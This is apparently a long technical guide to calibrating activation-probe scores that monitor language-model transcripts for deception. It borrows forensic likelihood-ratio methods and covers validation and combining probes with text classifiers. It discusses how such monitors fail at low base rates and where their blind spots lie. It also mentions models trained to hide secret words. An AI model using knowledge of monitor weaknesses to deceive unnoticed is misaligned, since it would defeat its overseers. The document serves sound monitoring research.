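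Some forensic researchers, notably Neumann and Ausdemore, argue that examiners shouldn't use score-based ratios at all because they can mislead in particular cases. Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024) reply with a proof in *Common or specific source, features or scores*. They show that if a decision-maker updates correctly on a score and then picks the action with the lowest expected loss, that loss is on average no higher than it would be without the score. Intuitively, someone who learns the score can still choose whatever they would have chosen without it. Using the full data is on average at least as good as using the score. In an individual case, though, adding the score or moving from the score to the full data can lead to a worse decision.

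Vergeer reaches a similar conclusion in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (2026), and finds that the best-performing types of system tend to be the hardest to build. Both results assume that the ratio is correct for the score, so they can't be relied on when a company's calibration set doesn't match its traffic.

Calculating the full likelihood ratio for a probe is infeasible with ordinary amounts of data. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a single multidimensional bell curve needs about 8.4 million parameters to describe their averages and how they vary together, and the company has only 1,200 transcripts. Direct modelling is difficult even with far fewer measurements. In *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026), Vergeer used a new training method to model 18 chemical measurements of glass directly. The method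 reduced the average penalty for misleading ratios 4.5-fold compared with earlier direct models, but the best existing system still did 1.5 times better.

A practical compromise is to keep the score but calculate separate likelihood ratios for stories and other transcripts, if the company has enough of both.

### How strong a claim the counts can support

The company's ratio of 30 is uncertain because only 5 honest transcripts fell in the band. For 5 out of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. Dividing 15% by each end gives likelihood ratios from about 13 to 92, so the chance of deception in ordinary traffic could be anywhere from 0.6% to 4.4%.

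That range covers only the uncertainty about honest transcripts. The 15% is uncertain too, because 30 out of 200 is compatible with a true share between about 10% and 21%. A standard approximation shows how much each count contributes:

variance of ln LR ≈ (1/30 − 1/200) + (1/5 − 1/1,000)

The first bracket is about 0.03 and the second about 0.20, so the honest transcripts account for nearly nine tenths of the variance, and labelling more deceptive ones would hardly reduce it. If the company labelled 10,000 honest transcripts and found 50 in the band, the range due to the honest transcripts alone would shrink to between 23 and 40.

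These ranges are too narrow if many of the transcripts are related, for example because they came from the same account.

The top band needs a different calculation, because none of the 1,000 honest transcripts scored there. If the true share of honest transcripts that score in this band is q, the chance of finding none among 1,000 is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when q is about 0.3%, so the company can rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases.

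The band contains 15% of the deceptive transcripts, and dividing that by 0.3% gives a likelihood ratio of 50. The true ratio may be much higher, but the company can't support a claim much above 50, even though counting gives an infinite ratio and the logistic line gives 1,800.

To support a ratio of 1,000 for a band that contains 15% of positives, the company would need about 20,000 honest transcripts, none of which score in the band. It could take them from ordinary traffic, but about 10 of the 20,000 would be deceptive and one or two of those would probably score in the band, so someone would have to read every transcript that did.

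### Capping the ratio

The empirical lower and upper bound (ELUB) method, proposed by Vergeer et al. in 2016, automatically caps extreme likelihood ratios. The Netherlands Forensic Institute provides a free software implementation in its `lir.algorithms.bayeserror` module.

Suppose an automated rule acts whenever the likelihood ratio is at least t. A threshold of t makes sense when flagging 1% of honest transcripts would cost t times as much overall as missing 1% of deceptive ones. If the rule misses a share M of deceptive transcripts and flags a share F of honest ones, its relative cost is

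M + t × F

Never acting would miss every deceptive transcript, giving a loss of 1. ELUB adds one imaginary honest transcript that the rule wrongly flags, then checks whether using the rule still gives a lower loss than never acting. The upper bound is the highest t that passes this test.

In the company's set, roughly the top 15% of deceptive transcripts score higher than every honest one. A rule that flagged only those would have M = 0.85. With the imaginary transcript, F would be 1 in 1,001. The cost is below 1 as long as

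0.85 + t / 1,001 < 1

so the cap is about 150. The logistic line's ratio of 1,800 for a score of 0.99 becomes 150, while the 31 for a score of 0.85 stays as it is. The lower bound works the same way, with an imaginary deceptive transcript that gets a very low ratio.

The cap of 150 is three times the 50 from the rule of three because ELUB allows for one high-scoring honest transcript in 1,001, whereas the 95% limit allows for three in 1,000. ELUB prevents the most extreme claims, but a capped ratio can still be higher than the company can support with 95% confidence.

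The main drawback is that all scores above the cap get the same ratio, even if some are stronger evidence than others. Reviewers can still use the raw scores to decide which of those transcripts to read first. Morrison and Poh found that ELUB was usually the least accurate of the methods they tried on simulated data, but the simulated scores followed two bell curves of equal width, exactly as some of the other methods assume. On real scores from comparing face images, where that assumption failed, adding ELUB to a two-bell-curve method made that method more accurate.

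### Shrinking the ratio towards 1

Shrinkage moves every ratio closer to 1, and the less data there is, the more it moves them. Morrison and Poh illustrate the need for it with a real case in which the speaker in a phone call was one of two sisters and the analysts had only five recordings of each. Every method gave the younger sister as the more likely speaker, but the methods differed on how strong the evidence was.

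| Method | Likelihood ratio for the younger sister |
|---|---|
| Two bell curves of equal width | 1,700,000,000,000,000,000 |
| Bayesian version of the two curves | 2,439 |
| Two bell curves with ELUB | 5 |
| Logistic regression with shrinkage | 4.6 |

Ten recordings can't support a ratio of more than a quintillion, which came from the far edges of the bell curves, where there were no data. The Bayesian version allows for uncertainty about each curve's average and width, which makes the curves broader and brings the ratio closer to 1. Even so, Morrison and Poh doubt that so few recordings could justify the largest Bayesian ratios.

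Their version of logistic regression adds imaginary data. At every calibration score, it places one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative with very small weights, which add up to the weight of five real examples. The imaginary data contain no information about which scores are suspicious, so they flatten the line. They have a large effect on ten recordings but very little on the company's 1,200 transcripts, so this kind of shrinkage would not fix the company's ratio of 1,800 at a score of 0.99. That ratio would still need a cap.

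This shrinkage made the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), a penalty for weak or misleading ratios, 4% to 11% higher on two sets of voice scores and two sets of face scores than ordinary logistic regression did. The weight of five is also arbitrary, as Morrison and Poh acknowledge. A larger weight would protect more against overstatement but lose more accuracy.

Understating strong evidence against a defendant is usually the safer mistake in a criminal trial, but understating evidence of deception may not be safer for a company that monitors its models. A score between 0.9 and 0.95 has a likelihood ratio of 75, which means a 3.6% chance of deception in ordinary traffic. If the company shrank the ratio to 50, the chance would be 2.4%. A rule that sends every transcript above 3% to a reviewer would then skip the band, which contains 15% of the lies. The company should therefore give the rule's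 designer both the original ratio and the shrunken one.

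## Testing whether the likelihood ratios are calibrated

A likelihood ratio from any of these methods can be wrong if the calibration set was too small or the fitted curve had the wrong shape. To check for this, the company needs labelled transcripts that it did not use to train the probe or fit the conversion.

### The likelihood ratio of a likelihood ratio

Anyone with labelled transcripts can treat a reported ratio as evidence in its own right and count how often it occurs. If the company reports a ratio of 30 for 15% of deceptive transcripts and 0.5% of honest ones, then a report of "30" really is 30 times as probable for a deceptive transcript. Ratios are calibrated if this works for every reported value r:

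P(reported LR = r | H₁) / P(reported LR = r | H₂) = r

*Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps, 2021) gives an example of a miscalibrated system. It reports a likelihood ratio of 10 for 50 out of 100 positives and 90 out of 100 negatives. The correct ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56, so the system reports weak evidence for the negative hypothesis as fairly strong evidence for the positive one.

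Calibration also constrains how the ratios for positives relate to those for negatives. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) prove in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* that if the logarithms of calibrated ratios follow a normal distribution with mean m for positives, they follow one with mean −m for negatives, and both distributions have variance 2m. Real ratios rarely fit this pattern, so most tests work directly from the ratios.

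### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The usual overall measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. It gives each test transcript a penalty, averages the penalties for positives and negatives separately, and takes half the sum:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over positives + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over negatives]

Here is the calculation for three deceptive transcripts and three honest ones.

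| Transcript | Reported LR | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 30 | 0.05 |
| Deceptive | 10 | 0.14 |
| Deceptive | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| Honest | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Honest | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Honest | 3 | 2.00 |

The averages are 0.59 and 0.78, so Cllr is about 0.68. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 gets a penalty of log₂(2) = 1 for every transcript, and so a Cllr of 1. These six ratios are therefore better than no evidence, although two of them favor the wrong hypothesis.

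If the last honest transcript got a ratio of 300 instead of 3, its penalty would rise to 8.23 and Cllr to about 1.72, which is worse than reporting nothing. An infinite ratio for an honest transcript would make Cllr infinite, which is another reason for the company to cap its top band.

Cllr is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a team gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the correct likelihood ratio. Overstating or understating the strength of the evidence raises the expected penalty.

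### Discrimination and calibration parts

A high Cllr can mean that the scores don't separate the groups well, or that they do but the ratios are the wrong size. To tell these apart, analysts run PAV on the test ratios and recalculate Cllr. PAV finds the best ratios that keep the same order, so the recalculated value, Cllr-min, measures discrimination. The difference between Cllr and Cllr-min, called Cllr-cal, measures calibration.

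In the first example, PAV changes the ratios of 0.05 and 0.2 to 0, those of 0.5 and 3 to 1, and those of 10 and 30 to infinity. Cllr-min is 0.33 and Cllr-cal is 0.35. In the second example, with the ratio of 300, Cllr-min is 0.54 and Cllr-cal is 1.18, so most of the loss comes from the size of that ratio rather than its rank.

Splitting Cllr into discrimination and calibration shows whether recalibrating would help. When McCarthy and colleagues used phone data to tell train journeys from tram journeys, Cllr was 1.02, with 0.94 from discrimination and 0.08 from calibration. Better calibration could do little to improve that system, because the data barely distinguish the two kinds of journey. The study also shows that accuracy is a poor way to choose a classifier, since one that was right 86.2% of the time had a worse average Cllr (0.76) than one that was right 85.0% of the time (0.50).

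The test must use new transcripts. On the company's calibration set, with the top band capped at 150, the banded ratios have a Cllr of 0.49 and a Cllr-cal below 0.001. The Cllr-cal is meaningless here because the company calculated the ratios from those same transcripts.

*In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* (Morrison, 2021) objects to Cllr-cal even on new data. PAV is fitted to and evaluated on the same test ratios, so it also fits their random variation, and even a well-calibrated system will appear to have some calibration error. Morrison accepts such measures for developing systems, but thinks a court should instead ask whether the calibration method and data were appropriate.

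The objection is sound, but simulation can address much of it. The company can simulate thousands of test sets from its own banded counts, assuming its ratios are perfectly calibrated, and calculate Cllr-cal for each. If the value from the real test set is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

Morrison also describes a case in which the speakers had West Yorkshire accents and the police had covertly recorded one of them in a noisy car, but the calibration data were clean recordings of people with standard southern English accents. If an analyst chooses the test data by the same mistaken criteria as the calibration data, no test will reveal the mistake. The company would have the same problem if its calibration and test sets both contained only prompted lies.

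### Values from forensic systems

There is no agreed value for a good Cllr. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated systems and found that 80 reported Cllr, none of which were about DNA. The values varied widely, even within a single field. The table adds the phone study and the glass measurements that Vergeer modelled directly in 2026.

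| System | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Speaker comparison, range across published systems | 0.0002 to 0.98 |
| Face comparison, range across published systems | 0.12 to 1.66 |
| Phone activity, average over 171 pairs of activities | 0.50 |
| Glass, best earlier direct model | 0.15 |
| Glass, Vergeer's direct model, average of 21 runs | 0.034 |
| Glass, existing system with a separate calibration step | 0.022 |

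These differences arise partly from the type of evidence, since glass from two different panes usually differs in its chemistry, while many signatures look alike. They also depend on the test data, and van Lierop and colleagues suspect that the choice of data can matter more than the method. The company can fairly compare two versions of its probe on the same transcripts, but it can't tell from the table whether 0.49 is good or bad.

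Cllr also has limits as a summary. A high Cllr-cal doesn't show which ratios are wrong, by how much, or in which direction.

### Tippett plots

A Tippett plot shows all the test ratios at once, with the likelihood ratio on a logarithmic horizontal axis. One curve shows the share of positives with at least that ratio, and the other shows the same for negatives.

For the company's calibration counts, the curves for deceptive and honest transcripts are at 80% and 8% at a ratio of 1. This means that 20% of deceptive transcripts get a ratio that points towards honesty, and 8% of honest ones get a ratio that points towards deception. At a ratio of 30, the curves are at 45% and 0.7%. A wide gap between the curves means that the ratios separate deceptive from honest transcripts well. A long right tail on the honest curve means that some honest transcripts get dangerously high ratios.

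The plot also allows a quick check on calibration. Hannig and Iyer (2021), in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, note that if ratios are calibrated, at most 1 in x negatives can have a ratio of x or more. So at most 3.3% of honest transcripts should reach a ratio of 30, and the company's 0.7% is well within that limit. Exceeding the limit is a clear warning, but a system can stay within it and still be badly calibrated.

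### Cross-entropy plots and the base rate

Cllr measures performance at prior odds of 1 to 1. An empirical cross-entropy plot extends it to other prior odds. For a base rate p and the corresponding prior odds O, the height of the curve is

p × mean of log₂(1 + 1/(LR × O)) over positives + (1 − p) × mean of log₂(1 + LR × O) over negatives

Each penalty is higher when a reader who combines the ratio with those prior odds would give the truth a lower probability. At even prior odds, the formula gives Cllr.

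The plot usually has three curves: one for the system, one for a system that always reports a ratio of 1, and one for the system after PAV. The gap between the system's curves before and after PAV is the calibration error. A reader would do better to ignore the system and rely on the base rate wherever the system's original curve rises above the curve for a ratio of 1.

In Vergeer's glass study, the run examined most closely had a Cllr of 0.0225, of which only 0.007 was calibration error. By the usual standards this is an excellent result. But when the prior odds were 1 to 1,000 or lower, the system did worse than always reporting a likelihood ratio of 1. Vergeer traced the failure to the largest ratios, which were badly calibrated because a few pairs of fragments from different panes had received very high ratios.

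Deception in the company's ordinary traffic has prior odds of 1 to 1,999, or −3.3 on this scale. A monitor with errors like the glass system's could therefore pass a test at even odds and still be worse than no monitor on that traffic.

The earlier example of the logging bug shows how. The bug gives the maximum score to 1 honest transcript in 1,000, and the team reads a likelihood ratio of a million for that score off a fitted curve. If 99% of deceptive transcripts get the maximum score, the correct ratio is 990. The team reports a ratio of 0.01 for all other scores, which is about right.

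| What the team reports for the maximum score | Cross-entropy at even odds | Cross-entropy at 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct ratio, 990 | 0.046 | 0.0015 |
| A million | 0.050 | 0.0091 |
| A ratio of 1 for this and every other score | 1 | 0.0062 |

When deceptive and honest transcripts are equally common, overstating the likelihood ratio a thousandfold barely changes the result. Among 1,000 of each, 991 transcripts get the maximum score and 990 of those are deceptive, so a reader who feels certain that a transcript with that score is deceptive is nearly always right. In ordinary traffic, about 33% of transcripts with the maximum score are deceptive, but a reader who believes the reported ratio of a million will put the chance of deception at 99.8%.

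The benchmark, which is the penalty for always reporting a likelihood ratio of 1, also changes with the base rate. It falls from 1 at even odds to 0.0062 at the lower base rate, because a reader who assumes that every transcript is honest will rarely be wrong there. The penalty from the false alarms falls only from about 0.010 to 0.009, so it goes from about 1% of the benchmark to more than 100%.

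Morrison argues that a system with a Cllr below 1 provides useful information, so using it is better than using nothing, other things being equal. The glass result shows that such a system can be worse than nothing when the prior odds are far from even. Vergeer notes that a system calibrated over its whole range would beat a constant ratio of 1 at any prior odds, so the remedy is to fix or cap the extreme ratios.

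The company doesn't need a test set with one deceptive transcript in 2,000, because the formula reweights the two groups, but it needs enough honest transcripts to catch rare false alarms. A sample of 1,000 honest transcripts would contain no examples of the logging bug 37% of the time, and the cross-entropy plot would then look fine. By the rule of three, the company would need about 6,000 honest transcripts with no extreme false alarms to rule out such alarms being as common as deception.

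### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers use the abbreviation ECE for expected calibration error, while forensic papers use it for empirical cross-entropy. The University of Washington's *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics* defines expected calibration error as the average gap between a predicted probability and the actual frequency of positives, weighted by how often each prediction occurs:

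expected calibration error = sum over v of P(prediction = v) × |actual frequency at v − v|

Expected calibration error is unsuitable for rare events because it gives almost no weight to the predictions that matter most. In the logging-bug example, only about 0.15% of ordinary transcripts get the maximum score. The team's probability for transcripts with that score is wrong by 67 percentage points, yet the expected calibration error is about 0.001, which looks excellent. A monitor that gave every transcript a 0.05% chance of deception would score a perfect 0, even though it couldn't help anyone tell deceptive transcripts from ordinary ones.

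### Finding which ratios are wrong

Two newer tests measure how far off the ratios themselves are. Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps proposed devPAV, which compares the reported ratios with those PAV would assign. The analyst plots the logarithm of each PAV ratio against the logarithm of the reported one, then measures the area between this line and the diagonal where the two are equal, from the lowest ratio of any positive to the highest ratio of any negative. devPAV is that area divided by the length of the range.

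In the first example with six transcripts, the range runs from 0.5 to 3, and PAV gives both ends a ratio of 1. Dividing the area of 0.159 by the length of 0.778 gives a devPAV of 0.20, which is an average error in base-10 logarithms and equals a factor of 1.6. With the ratio of 300, devPAV rises to 0.83, or a factor of 6.7.

In simulations with 50 to 300 positives, devPAV was at least as good as Cllr-cal at distinguishing good calibration from bad under almost all conditions. Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps recommend using both metrics. However, the simulated log-ratios all followed bell curves, and real ones may not. Morrison's objection to fitting PAV on the test data applies to devPAV too. Neither metric shows whether the errors overstate or understate the evidence.

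Hannig and Iyer's test checks calibration separately for each range of likelihood ratios. If the ratios are calibrated, the share of all positives whose ratios fall in a range should equal the sum of the negatives' ratios in that range divided by the total number of negatives.

Suppose the company tests 200 new deceptive transcripts and 1,000 new honest ones. It finds that 50 deceptive transcripts, or 25%, get ratios between 10 and 100. So do 12 honest ones, eight with a ratio of 30 and four with a ratio of 75. The expected share of deceptive transcripts is

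(8 × 30 + 4 × 75) / 1,000 = 54%

Since the actual share is 25%, ratios in this range overstate the evidence by a factor of about 2.2. With only 12 honest transcripts, a rough 95% interval for that factor is 1.1 to 4.2. Hannig and Iyer calculate such intervals more carefully and plot them for each tenfold range of ratios.

Researchers applied the calibration test to several published forensic systems. A system for comparing car paint had an AUROC of 0.982, but when it reported a likelihood ratio of 12,000, it overstated the evidence by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000, so the ratio should have been between 0.12 and 12. A system for comparing glass understated ratios below 10 and overstated those between 10 and 1,000, so its errors would partly cancel in any overall average. A system for comparing inks, tested on 40 matching pairs and 780 non-matching pairs, was close to calibrated.

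The amount of data affects what the test can detect. In a simulation with 100 positives and 5,000 negatives, the test detected miscalibration only in some ranges. With 100,000 of each, it clearly detected an error of about threefold, which Hannig and Iyer think many users would consider unimportant. With enough data, the test will find some error in almost any system, so a pass criterion should limit the size of the error rather than require that there be no detectable error.

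Neither method can check ratios in a range that contains only positives or only negatives. The company's top band, which carries its strongest claims, is one such range. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Assessing LR system performance* documents free functions for Cllr, its two parts and devPAV. It calls the property they test "consistency" and uses "calibration" only for the process of converting scores into likelihood ratios.

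### Checks on language-model internals

Researchers have rarely tested readings of language-model activations this strictly. The calibration curves for high-stakes probes came from test sets in which half the cases were positive. The most thorough recent study, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), examines whether an activation oracle's confidence matches how often it is right. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

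They used models trained to keep one of 20 words secret and asked four oracles to name the word from the activations. They then compared five ways of measuring confidence, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle.

An oracle's stated numerical confidence was useless. Its expected calibration error was between 0.56 and 0.78, and its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.40 and 0.53. One oracle answered "100" almost every time. Having the oracle score each of the 20 candidate words instead gave an error between 0.08 and 0.13 and an AUROC of at least 0.92. Without a list of candidates, the most reliable method was to sample 20 answers and use the share that agreed as the confidence. Five labelled words were enough to tune this method.

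Torrielli and colleagues also fitted a correction on half the data. This gave nearly every method a low calibration error, even those with misleading raw confidence, but it could not improve the order of the scores. A low calibration error after such a correction therefore doesn't mean that the confidence is informative, and the researchers always report AUROC beside it.

This is good evidence about oracles on one task, but it doesn't test the monitoring problem. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples, far above a base rate of 1 in 2,000. The study also sorted confidence into ten equal bins, which would not work for the company because even a ratio at the cap of 150 gives only a 7% chance of deception in ordinary traffic. Every transcript would therefore fall into the lowest bin, and the test would check only whether the average probability matched the base rate.

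The oracles' accuracy varied tenfold between secret words, so a confidence level could also be right on average but wrong for a particular word. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) treats calibration in several subpopulations at once as a separate requirement, and notes that probabilities seldom meet it perfectly.

### A validation checklist

The company should set its pass criteria before it scores any test transcripts, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose limits that the probe meets. The figures below suit this example and are not an official standard.

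1. Freeze the probe, the conversion and the cap. Write down the criteria, and name someone outside the probe team to apply them.

2. Collect 200 new deceptive transcripts and 10,000 from ordinary traffic, with no account or source prompt in common with the earlier sets. People should read every traffic transcript with a ratio of 30 or more, mixed with lower-scoring ones so that they can't guess the score. Move any lies they find to the deceptive group only if the sampling weights allow for how they were found; otherwise leave them out.

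3. Calculate Cllr and its parts. The probe passes if Cllr is below 0.6 and Cllr-cal is no higher than 95% of the values from simulated calibrated systems of the same size.

4. Draw the cross-entropy curve for base rates from 1 in 200 to 1 in 3,000, which is about the lowest that 10,000 honest transcripts can check. Repeat the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the accounts. The probe passes if it beats a constant ratio of 1 at every base rate in at least 95% of them.

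5. Run Hannig and Iyer's test on each tenfold range of ratios. A range passes if its whole 95% interval lies within a factor of 3 of perfect calibration. If the interval is too wide to decide, call the range untested and lower the cap to the top of the highest range that passed.

6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for stories, long inputs and any other group that reviewers will meet often. Where a group has too few transcripts, report that its ratios are untested and don't apply the overall result to it.

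7. If the probe fails, correct the conversion and test it on new transcripts. Once the company has used a test set to make a correction, that set has become calibration data.

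## Combining the score with other evidence

A likelihood ratio that passes these tests still covers only the probe score. The company may also run a classifier on the transcript's text, and a reviewer will read the transcript. The probe, the classifier and the reviewer all rely on largely the same words, so their evidence overlaps. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would repeat the mistake made at Sally Clark's trial, where an expert witness squared the probability of one cot death to get the probability of two.

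### The rule for two pieces of evidence

Let E₁ be a probe score between 0.8 and 0.9, and E₂ an alarm from a text classifier. The likelihood ratio for both together is

joint LR = P(E₁ | H₁) / P(E₁ | H₂) × P(E₂ | E₁, H₁) / P(E₂ | E₁, H₂)

The first ratio is the probe's usual 30. The second compares how often the classifier flags deceptive transcripts with how often it flags honest ones, counting only transcripts with a probe score in the band.

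Suppose the classifier flags 60% of the deceptive transcripts in the calibration set and 3% of the honest ones, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying 30 by 20 gives 600. But suppose both detectors respond to the phrase "I have double-checked this", which is common in the deceptive transcripts and rare in the honest ones. The counts might then look like this:

| Evidence | Deceptive (of 200) | Honest (of 1,000) | Likelihood ratio |
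|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score in the band | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Classifier alarm | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| Both | 27 | 4 | 34 |
| Probe score in the band, no classifier alarm | 3 | 1 | 15 |

Within the band, the classifier flags 90% of the deceptive transcripts and 80% of the honest ones. Its alarm therefore multiplies the odds of deception by only 1.1, and the joint ratio is 34. In ordinary traffic, this ratio gives a 1.7% chance of deception, whereas a ratio of 600 would give 23%.

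The joint ratio of 34 is rough because it is based on four honest transcripts. But even if the classifier had flagged only one of the five honest transcripts in the band, the ratio would be 135, still far below 600.

Dependence can also make the joint ratio higher than the product. If the probe's false alarms were mostly stories and the classifier never flagged stories, an alarm from both would be stronger evidence than the product indicates. To check for dependence, the company has to compare the two scores separately among deceptive transcripts and among honest ones. The overall correlation can't reveal it, because any two useful detectors tend to score deceptive transcripts higher, so their scores will correlate anyway.

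*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports half of this comparison, the half that covers attacks. Researchers at Anthropic ran a probe and two text classifiers on about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous weapons information. The two text classifiers ranked the attempts more similarly to each other than the probe and a text classifier did. Averaging the probe's output with a text classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' outputs, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier. The paper's correlations don't cover harmless chats, and a likelihood ratio also depends on how often the detectors raise false alarms on the same ones.

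### Logistic fusion

Counting every combination of scores takes too much data. Seven bands for each detector would make 49 combinations, and the company has only five honest transcripts in one of its probe bands. Forensic scientists usually extend logistic regression instead, which Morrison calls fusion. It turns the scores from several systems into a single likelihood ratio:

ln LR = α + β₁ × z₁ + β₂ × z₂

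Here z₁ and z₂ are the two detectors' outputs before the sigmoid. The company fits the weights on calibration transcripts that have both scores, then subtracts the calibration set's prior log-odds from the constant, as it did for the probe alone.

Fusion allows for overlap because it fits both weights together. If the classifier were an exact copy of the probe, the two weights would add up to the probe's original 1.41, so a score of 0.85 would keep its ratio of 31.

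*The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), software for speaker recognition, finds the fusion weights by minimising a function very similar to Cllr. It can also account for each recording's quality, and a probe team could include transcript length in the same way. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) applies fusion to two systems that compare authors' writing.

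This formula is weak because each score adds the same amount of evidence whatever the other score is. In the company's example, a classifier alarm has a ratio of 1.1 inside the probe's band and about 21 outside it. A single weight would fall between these two values, and so overstate the evidence when both detectors respond to the phrase. The company should therefore compare the fused ratios with actual counts, at least for the combinations that lead to the most serious action. The fused ratio also needs its own cap and validation.

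### What activations can add to the text

A model calculates its activations from the text it has read. Anyone who knew that text and the model's weights could, in principle, repeat the calculation and get the same activations, whether or not the model was being deceptive. Given the text, then,

P(activations | text, H₁) / P(activations | text, H₂) = 1

The probe adds nothing for an ideal reader who has already drawn all the evidence from the text. Gao proves this for activation monitors. It follows from the data-processing inequality, which *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) states as the rule that processing data can only lose information.

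The limit applies only if the reader has everything the model read and knows the model's weights. A reviewer who can't see the system prompt or the model's private reasoning may get evidence about them from the activations. No human reviewer knows the weights, and a transcript alone may not reveal whether the model had learned the right answer before it gave a wrong one.

Real readers also miss things that are in the text. Similarly, most chess players would learn something from a program's verdict on whether White can force a win, even though the position already determines the answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information relative to a learner with limited data and proves that, under this definition, processing can increase information.

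*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures what a representation contributes beyond a chosen baseline. The company could similarly measure what the probe adds to its text classifier by comparing the Cllr of the classifier alone with that of the fused system on new transcripts. If fusion doesn't lower Cllr, the probe isn't helping that classifier.

Results from such comparisons vary a lot. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes separated unsafe prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On a second set of prompts, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text-only classifier scored 0.64. Gao found that adding activations to a word-based monitor raised detection of high-stakes inputs from 38% to 64%, at thresholds meant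 to allow at most 5% false alarms. On the test with hidden instructions, the word-based monitor, which also used a language model, caught two of the 38 positive cases, and the combined monitor caught one.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) shows that a probe can help without access to the model that wrote the text. The probe checks for unsupported claims using the activations of a second model as it reads the answer. Combining the probe with a text-based detector raised AUROC from 0.864 for the detector alone to 0.924. The second model had no inside information about how the answer was produced, so the gain must come from making evidence in the text easier to use.

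Other results suggest heavy overlap. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that simple classifiers that count words and short phrases recognised malicious prompts with over 95% accuracy in most tests, close to the accuracy of probes, and infers that both rely on surface patterns. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that they use the same patterns, but it is a good reason to measure how dependent their scores are before combining them. EleutherAI's retrospective on a deception-detection competition reports that monitors without access to activations did better than expected, partly because a language model acting as judge can use its own knowledge to guess what the suspect model knows. Probes worked fairly well within single scenarios but could respond to irrelevant signals elsewhere.

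### Using the same score twice

Probe scores often determine which transcripts a reviewer sees. Suppose the company sends every transcript that scores above 0.8 to a review queue. According to the calibration counts, 45% of deceptive transcripts and 0.7% of honest ones score that high. From 400,000 ordinary transcripts, the queue would receive 90 deceptive ones and about 2,800 honest ones, so 3.1% of the queue would be deceptive.

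A reviewer who works through the queue will learn that about 3.1% of its transcripts are deceptive. If the reviewer then opens a transcript with a score of 0.85 and combines that rate with the likelihood ratio of 30 shown beside the score, the result is a 49% chance of deception. The correct figure is still 1.5%. Deception is more common in the queue than in ordinary traffic only because the probe selected the transcripts, so the 3.1% already includes evidence from the score.

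| Starting point | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Chance of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1 to 1,999 | 30 | 1.5% |
| Queue, with a ratio calculated for the queue | 1 to 31 | 0.47 | 1.5% |
| Queue, with the original ratio (wrong) | 1 to 31 | 30 | 49% |

The ratio of 0.47 comes from counting only transcripts in the queue. The 0.8 to 0.9 band contains 30 of the 90 deceptive ones (33%) and 1,999 of the 2,799 honest ones (71%). Dividing the original ratio by the ratio for entering the queue gives the same answer:

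LR within the queue = 30 / (45% / 0.7%) = 0.47

A score of 0.85 is low for this queue, so it is weak evidence of honesty compared with the other transcripts there. Both correct methods give the same answer, but the report has to state which set of transcripts the base rate describes. Most reviewers will find it simpler to use the base rate for all traffic with the original ratio.

The same double counting can happen after a review. If a language model sees the score before it judges the transcript, its verdict already reflects the score, and multiplying by 30 afterwards counts the score again.

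A score can sometimes be used in two places without error. In the production system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's. That sum is a new raw score. Running the whole system on labelled cases and calibrating the final score would give a likelihood ratio that accounts for both the selection and the overlap.

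### Judging the transcript before seeing the score

Reviewers have to combine the score with their own reading, usually without doing any arithmetic. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts do this by asking 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. They compared the answers with the combined judgement of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance. In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did help them.

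A reviewer would make the second error if they became suspicious on reading "I have double-checked this" and then multiplied the odds by 30 because the probe had responded to the same phrase.

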